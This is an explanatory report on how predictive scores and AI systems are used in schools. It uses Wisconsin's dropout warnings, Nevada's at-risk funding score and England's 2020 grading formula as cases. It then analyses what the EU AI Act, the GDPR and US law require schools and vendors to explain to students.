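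The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no set guidance on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Without those records, nobody can tell which kind of support made the difference if the labels helped students.

The evidence for early warning systems is slightly better elsewhere. In a randomised trial in 73 schools in three other Midwestern states, schools with such a system had somewhat less chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grade averages, though *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failures also fell in the trial.

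Individual predictions may not have been necessary. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Among the 11% of students ranked most at risk, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the first model and 68% for the second. If extra help raises every such student's chances by the same amount, helping the students on either list would produce the same number of additional graduates. The school-level list is cheaper and easier to explain, but it misses struggling students in successful schools.

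### Nevada's funding score

Nevada used to provide extra money for every low-income student. Since the 2023–24 school year, it has instead provided this money for students whose Infinite Campus score is in the lowest fifth statewide. The score runs from 50 to 150, and a low score means the student is less likely to graduate on time. In the 2025 fiscal year, the state provided $3,294 for each student in the lowest fifth, unless it already paid more for the student as an English learner or through special education.

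The change caused an outcry because the number of funded students fell by more than three quarters. A 2023 law, not the algorithm, determined the new number. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* (2024) explains that the law defined at-risk students as the 20% of students most in need of help to graduate. Any ranking, even a random one, would have put about 97,000 students in that group, and about a third of them already brought in money under another funding category. *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a 2024 New York Times article carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, instead says the AI system had calculated that the old count was far too high. Even a perfect explanation of a student's score would not have shown a principal that the law had caused the drop.

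The total amount of at-risk money went up, as these figures from the Nevada Department of Education show:

| | Old definition | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, funded students | 271,618 | 63,049 | 60,727 |
| Nevada, at-risk money | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |
| Washoe County (Reno), funded students | 17,991 | 4,912 | 3,147 |
| Washoe County, at-risk money | $4.3 million | $15.4 million | $10.4 million |

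Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* correctly reports that Washoe County lost a third of its at-risk money in 2024, but the district still received more than twice as much as under the old definition. Some schools clearly lost money under the new definition. At Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools near Las Vegas, the number of students counted as at-risk fell from well over 2,000 to 70. At the state's rates of $303 per at-risk student under the old definition and about $2,900 under the new one, its at-risk money would have fallen from more than $600,000 to about $200,000.

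There are no published error rates by group. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, report only the share of each group that the score selects: 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students in 2023–24. These differences may reflect real differences in graduation rates, errors in the model, or both. Finding out would require following students in each group and counting how many selected students graduated and how many unselected students did not. Tanner and colleagues call the score more precise than broad categories such as foster care, but only on the assumption that it is accurate.

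The company removed race, gender and birth country from the inputs before the 2024–25 school year, so the selection rates may have changed since. But removing race may not shrink the gaps, because home language, discipline records and other inputs can carry some of the same information.

The group of funded students also changes a great deal from year to year. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, 27% of funded students lost their place because of a change in score, and new students equal to 30% of the original group gained one. Under direct certification, which identifies children whose families receive certain kinds of public assistance, the figures would have been 12% and 9%. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (2026), by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, argues that students lose their funding just as the extra help begins to work. That probably happens to some,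 but a student can also move out of the lowest fifth because other students' scores fell or because staff entered data differently. Tanner and colleagues do not separate these causes.

District officials can see each student's score and the list of factors, but the weights are secret. The Nevada Independent describes an evaluation by the Guinn Center, a policy research group, which found that some principals did not know what the factors were. Their schools may have failed to record information that affects the score. With an attribution for each student, staff could have seen when a missing record was keeping a struggling student above the cut-off.

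The dispute continues. The Nevada Commission on School Funding voted in March 2024 to drop the fixed fifth, but its May 2026 slides, *Bill Draft Request* (2026), list this only as a possible subject for a bill. The commission also named the yearly swings in at-risk counts as a problem to solve in a March 2026 presentation (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2026). Educate Nevada Now says the school district around Las Vegas lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the past school year.

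### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to give the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject and to rank the students within each grade. A formula then predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well its 2020 students had done in earlier exams. Students received these grades in the order of their teachers' ranking.

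Suppose the formula predicts 2 As, 8 Bs, 20 Cs and 10 Ds for a class of 40, but five of the students would have earned an A in the exam. The top two students in the ranking get As. The other three get Bs, even though the teachers ranked everyone correctly, because nothing in those three students' work could have changed the number of As.

Ofqual tested the formula on data from 2019. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that it was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. (A levels are the exams that English students take at about 18, mostly to enter university.) Accuracy to within one grade is a generous standard, because it counts a B as accurate for a student who deserved an A, and that difference can lose the student a university place. In 2020 the process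 lowered 39% of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2%.

Since nobody sat the exams, nobody can calculate error rates for 2020. But the changes in results did differ by type of school. Ofqual reports these shares of A-level grades at A or above:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
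| Academy (state-funded, self-governing) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

A rule for small classes probably explains part of the gap. The formula was unreliable for small groups, so where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years, the process gave more weight to teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. Ofqual attributes the large increases in subjects such as music to this rule. The rule would also have favoured schools that teach in small classes, as many independent schools do.

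Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any group of students. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, also notes that the regulators' analyses found no widening of the gaps between groups. But those analyses compared large groups, so they could not show what happened to an unusually strong student at a school with weak past results. Hardly anyone looked at individual grades before the results came out, and the regulators expected appeals to deal with such cases.

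In England, an accurate explanation such as "You got a B because you were ranked third and the formula allowed two As" would have made the formula's main fault obvious. Ofqual had chosen this formula partly because it was easy to explain. It gave schools a film and a factsheet in July, but said in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would withhold the precise details until results day, when students received their grades. One reason, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, was concern that schools would have submitted different grades if they had known the method.

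The government and the regulator reversed their decision within days. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) records that students received the grade their teachers had given them unless the formula's grade was higher, and that Ofqual's chair apologised publicly.

### How a convincing explanation can do harm

Accurate facts about a student can make a wrong risk label seem correct. The students whom Perdomo and colleagues' full model ranked as most at risk had an average attendance of 88%, and their test scores were about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean. A counsellor who reads "high risk: attendance 88%, low maths score" can verify both facts, which may seem to confirm the label, though 61% of this group graduated on time. People may also be slow to challenge an AI's output, like the Greek teachers who corrected harsh grades less when they believed an AI had given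 them.

The facts used to predict graduation can be mistaken for its causes. Nevada's score includes how often a parent or guardian logs on to the school's website. If students whose parents log on often are more likely to graduate, that is probably because involved parents do many other things for their children. A school that saw "few log-ins" as the main reason for a low score might send parents reminders, which could raise the score without helping anyone graduate. The Nevada Independent reports a complaint that the secret weights make it hard to choose the right help for a student. Schools could not learn which help works from published weights, which would show only how each fact affects the score.

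An explanation of one student's risk also directs attention to that student rather than to the school. In Wisconsin, much of the information that predicted dropout was about schools, and five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts. A counsellor who sees a chart of absences and test scores will naturally think of tutoring or a call home. The counsellor is less likely to think of smaller classes or better facilities, and could not provide them anyway.

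When money or promotion depends on a score, people who are shown what raises it learn what to work on. Educate Nevada Now quotes a principal whose school had lost an earlier grant after its results improved. Some parents asked why the school shouldn't let results slide for a year to get the money back. People can also neglect what a score leaves out without intending to. A member of Nevada's school funding commission pointed out that students may do well academically and still suffer from depression or self-harm, which the score might miss. If a mastery estimate decides who moves up, a teacher has good reason to assign more of the product's exercises and less of anything the product can't mark, such as written proofs or discussion.

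Explanations of single students also hide unequal error rates, and even a school that looks for them can be misled by its choice of measure. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 students:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Did not graduate | 250 | 60 |
| Labelled high risk | 400 | 80 |
| Labelled high risk but graduated | 220 | 56 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were wrong | 55% | 70% |
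| Share of graduates who had been labelled high risk | 29% | 6% |
| Share of non-graduates whom the label missed | 28% | 60% |

The label is more reliable for group A in the sense that a smaller share of that group's high-risk labels are wrong. But group A students who go on to graduate are about five times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk as graduates in group B, and the label misses most of the group B students who needed help. When graduation rates differ this much between groups, a model usually can't equalise all three measures, so a school has to decide which mistake matters most. Missed students are the main concern if the label brings tutoring, but wrong labels are more serious if it keeps students out of advanced classes.

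### Compared with teachers' own judgement

Defenders of the models can fairly say that critics hold software to a standard that no teacher meets. Schools that stop using a model still have to decide whom to help, promote or fund, and teachers make mistakes too. Teachers also can't say exactly how much each factor counted in a judgement, and the reasons they sincerely give may have had little influence on it.

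England offers the best evidence on this point, because Ofqual collected teachers' grades for every student. If those grades had stood, the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 64.9%. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. That is reasonable for one student, but some students will have a bad day in any real exam, so the predictions were too high overall.

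Teachers at some schools also graded more generously than those at others, so two equally good students could get different grades. When the government abandoned the formula, it accepted this unfairness in place of the formula's. Since students kept the higher of their teacher's grade and the formula's, at least 13.9% of A-level grades must have been A*s.

Research that Ofqual relied on found that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. Ofqual therefore used teachers' rankings to order the students and the formula to decide how many received each grade. This was a sensible approach, and it kept national results close to those of earlier years, but it failed students whose class was stronger than previous classes in ways that their earlier exams did not show.

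Neither the Wisconsin nor the Nevada evaluation compared the model's predictions with what teachers would have predicted, so it is unknown whether schools learned anything new from the scores. Counsellors already know which students are often absent. The laboratory studies of teachers and tutors do not answer the question either, because the decisions in them had no lasting consequences for real students.

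A model has one clear advantage in that it leaves a record. Because Wisconsin had kept every prediction, Perdomo and colleagues could discover that the state's scores treated White and non-White students differently. Nobody has a comparable record of what counsellors thought of 215,000 eighth-graders. But a fault in a state's model affects every school at once, whereas a teacher's bias affects her own students. A teacher can also consider things that aren't in the data, such as a death in the family, if the student has a chance to mention them.

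A school could compare counsellors' judgment with the model's scores by asking counsellors to list the students they are most worried about before they see the scores. It would keep the counsellors' list and the model's list, record what help each student received, and check later who had passed or graduated. If the lists were equally accurate but missed different students, the school would do better to use both.

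## What the law requires schools and vendors to explain

Suppose a school admits students to an advanced mathematics course if they meet at least two of three conditions: a score of at least 70 on a written test, a teacher's recommendation, and a mastery estimate of at least 0.80 on the topic of functions, calculated by the school's practice software. One student scores 74 on the test, but her estimate is 0.72. Her teacher looks at the estimate and does not recommend her. She stays in the ordinary course, and her parents ask why.

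Accountability for this decision requires that someone at the school can state the reasons, that the student or her parents can contest them, and that someone else can use a record to settle the dispute.

An explanation of the software gives some of the reasons, because it can show which answers lowered the estimate. It can't show that the estimate counted twice, once as a condition and once by influencing the teacher. That happened outside the software, so the parents can learn it only from the school.

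*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an algorithm's decision against them if they don't know the reason for it. That is true, but the evidence they need depends on their objection. If the parents think the software misrecorded an answer, they can use an explanation to help find it. If they think 0.72 underestimates how well their daughter knows functions, they need a separate test. If they think the software underrates students who are still learning the language of instruction, they need error rates for that group, which an explanation of one student's estimate doesn't include.

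Settling the dispute requires a record of the student's answers and any hints, the estimate on the day of the decision, the model version, the cut-off and what the teacher saw. If the vendor has retrained the network since the decision, an explanation produced today describes a different model from the one that produced the estimate.

### Which school software the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, it lists four uses:

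- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes;
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can enter;
- monitoring students for cheating during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of which educational software the list of high-risk uses covers. The list does not cover tutoring software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises or dashboards that show teachers how students are progressing. It does cover software that writes end-of-unit reports if teachers use the reports to decide final grades. It also covers a tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes, even though a teacher can overrule the recommendation, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

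The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as averaging a student's grades. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their likely progress at school. A vendor is therefore unlikely to be able to use it for a mastery estimate that decides placement.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published for comment in May 2026, are less clear about practice software than their examples suggest. They first describe the evaluation of learning outcomes broadly enough to include finding gaps in mastery and directing students to their next lesson. They then limit the high-risk category to evaluations that count towards a final decision, which excludes most tutoring software. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that a final version is due by the end of the year.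 The guidelines interpret the law but do not bind courts.

A dropout warning like Wisconsin's would probably fall outside all four uses if schools relied on it only to offer help. Students might then have no claim under the high-risk rules, even if the warnings were much less accurate for some groups than for others.

### When a school becomes the provider

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider gives it. If the vendor in the example sells its software only for practice, the software is not high-risk when the school buys it. It becomes high-risk when the school uses the estimate for admission to the advanced course.

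A deployer who repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The original vendor normally has to help the new provider with information and technical access. But according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, this obligation does not apply if the vendor expressly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave a school responsible for documenting a neural network it cannot inspect. A school that wants to use mastery estimates for placement should get the vendor's written agreement first.

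### What the high-risk duties add

The provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation that includes the system's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant for. The provider must also build the system to log events automatically and must give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output. Where appropriate, these instructions must include the system's performance for particular groups. The Act does not require a model whose calculations people can read, so a vendor could comply with an opaque network if its documentation and instructions were good enough.

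The school must assign people with the training and authority to overrule the system to oversee it. These people must understand its limits and be aware that users tend to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, because teachers and tutors readily accepted wrong suggestions in experiments. The school must also tell students when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public schools must assess how such a system would affect students' rights before they first use it.

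Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so if a school decides on places in June and the parents object in January, the log may already have been deleted. The Act also does not explicitly require the log to contain everything needed to recalculate one student's estimate. A school that expects disputes should keep its own copy of the student's answers and the estimate, and record the model version.

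Checking error rates by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive data that European law normally restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, allows vendors and schools to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This provision does not require schools to run these checks.

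### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the list of high-risk uses did not change.

| Date | What applies to schools and their vendors |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including most systems that infer students' emotions |
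| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the four educational uses |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older systems intended for public authorities to comply |

Software already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new sales of the same product, so a private school could buy an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 without triggering the duties. A product intended for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030, even if unchanged. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a network on new students' data counts as a significant design change.

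A system that conforms to the relevant standards is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

### The right to an explanation of a decision

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The school, not the vendor, must provide this explanation. In the example, the school would have to disclose that the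 teacher saw the estimate before deciding whether to recommend the student.

She probably could not use this right today. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in the chapter on market surveillance and remedies. The July amendment did not postpone that chapter, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies educational software as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older software covers the whole Act, so it could delay the right further.

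The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It gives people the right to access their personal data, which should include the student's answers and her mastery estimate. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. The student could use the right to correct personal data if the software had stored another student's answers under her name, but not to change her own wrong answers afterwards.

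The GDPR generally prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. People subject to such decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, established what that information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough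 to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, not just plausible. A printout of the network's weights would be accurate but would not meet the standard, because a parent could not understand it.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A vendor therefore can't refuse a student's request just by claiming trade secrecy, but the student may not get to see all the information herself.

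Whether the ruling helps her depends on how much school staff decided for themselves. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. She can make the same argument if staff nearly always follow the mastery estimate, but it is much weaker if the teacher considered her classwork and would have refused to recommend her anyway.

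The GDPR thus gives students stronger rights to an explanation when teachers use less of their own judgment. Article 86 would partly fill this gap, because it covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person makes them. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. C-203/22 confirmed that the GDPR does contain this right, so Article 86 will mainly matter for decisions like this one, in which a teacher and a score both play a part.

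### Rules in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal law on student records. Schools that receive federal education funds must let parents, or students once they turn 18 or enter college, inspect education records within 45 days of a request. Schools must also respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret those records. A mastery estimate that the school keeps, or that a vendor keeps for the school, should count as an education record if it identifies the student.

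Parents can also ask the school to correct information that is inaccurate or misleading. If it refuses, they can have a hearing and then add a statement to the record. This procedure is for errors in records, not for disagreements with a grade or placement. Parents could use it to correct an answer stored under the wrong name, but not to overturn the school's cut-off of 0.80.

Public schools must also follow the constitutional guarantee of due process. In 2017, a federal court let Houston teachers pursue a due-process claim because their district used secret performance scores that the teachers could not check or reproduce. Teachers facing dismissal have a recognised interest in keeping their jobs, but a student may have no comparable claim to a place in an advanced course.

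State AI laws add some protection, but it is uneven. As passed in 2024, Colorado's law covered significant decisions about educational opportunities. It required the organisation making an adverse decision to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. In 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, so Colorado schools should check the current text.

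California's privacy regulations require businesses to comply with new rules on automated decisions, including some about education, by 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask how the technology reached a decision about them. The rules do not cover public schools, and they apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they would not help most students placed by a teacher.

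Federal guidance recommends that AI systems be explainable but gives students no new right to an explanation. In a July 2025 letter, the US Department of Education told schools they may spend federal grants on AI if they follow existing law. The letter's principles for responsible use include that AI systems should be transparent and explainable and that educators should lead how they are used.

### What the school could tell the student

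The software in the example is a neural network that uses attention, and it offers three kinds of explanation. All the numbers are invented.

The mastery chart shows that her estimate for functions fell after exercise 31, the last one before the decision. The school could truthfully write: "The software's estimate was 0.72 when we decided, and our cut-off was 0.80. It had been 0.83 before exercise 31, which the software recorded as wrong." Her parents would then have a number, a date and an exercise to check, but they would not learn whether she understands functions, or whether students with an estimate of 0.72 struggle in the advanced course.

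The attention chart shows that the network gave exercise 12 the largest weight, 0.40, when predicting her next answer. The school could report only that, and could not say that exercise 12 kept her out. The weight comes from a prediction about one exercise, not from the mastery estimate or the admission decision, and a large weight does not necessarily mean a large influence. If the school presented exercise 12 as the reason, her parents might focus their appeal on it, though she got it right, and overlook exercise 31.

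For the counterfactual, the school reruns the saved version of the network with exercise 31 marked right and gets an estimate of 0.86. It could write: "If the software had recorded exercise 31 as right, your estimate would have been 0.86. Together with your test score, that would have met two of our three conditions, and we would have admitted you." Of the three explanations, this comes closest to what the Court described in C-203/22, and it shows that one recorded answer determined the result.

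The counterfactual does not show that the student's answer to exercise 31 should have counted as right. Suppose the log shows that it counted as wrong only because she asked for a hint. The record is accurate under the software's own rule, so a request to correct it might fail. Her parents would have a better argument that the rule suits practice but not admission. Other changes might also have raised her estimate above 0.80, so a school that shows only one is choosing which part of her record she looks at. The counterfactual also does not mean that more practice now would prepare her for the course.

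The school also has to defend its cut-off, and its records are of limited help. Suppose 40 earlier students entered the course with estimates between 0.70 and 0.80, and 34 of them (85%) passed. That suggests the cut-off excludes many students who could cope. But under the two-of-three rule, all 40 had both a passing test score and a teacher's recommendation. This student has no recommendation, and the school has never admitted anyone with her combination of results, so the 85% pass rate may be too optimistic for her.

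A reviewer could settle most of the appeal without understanding the network. The student could take a short written test on functions, without hints, and a second teacher who has not seen the software's estimate could decide from her classwork whether to recommend her. If the teacher recommended her, she would meet two conditions with that recommendation and her existing test score of 74, whatever the software estimated.
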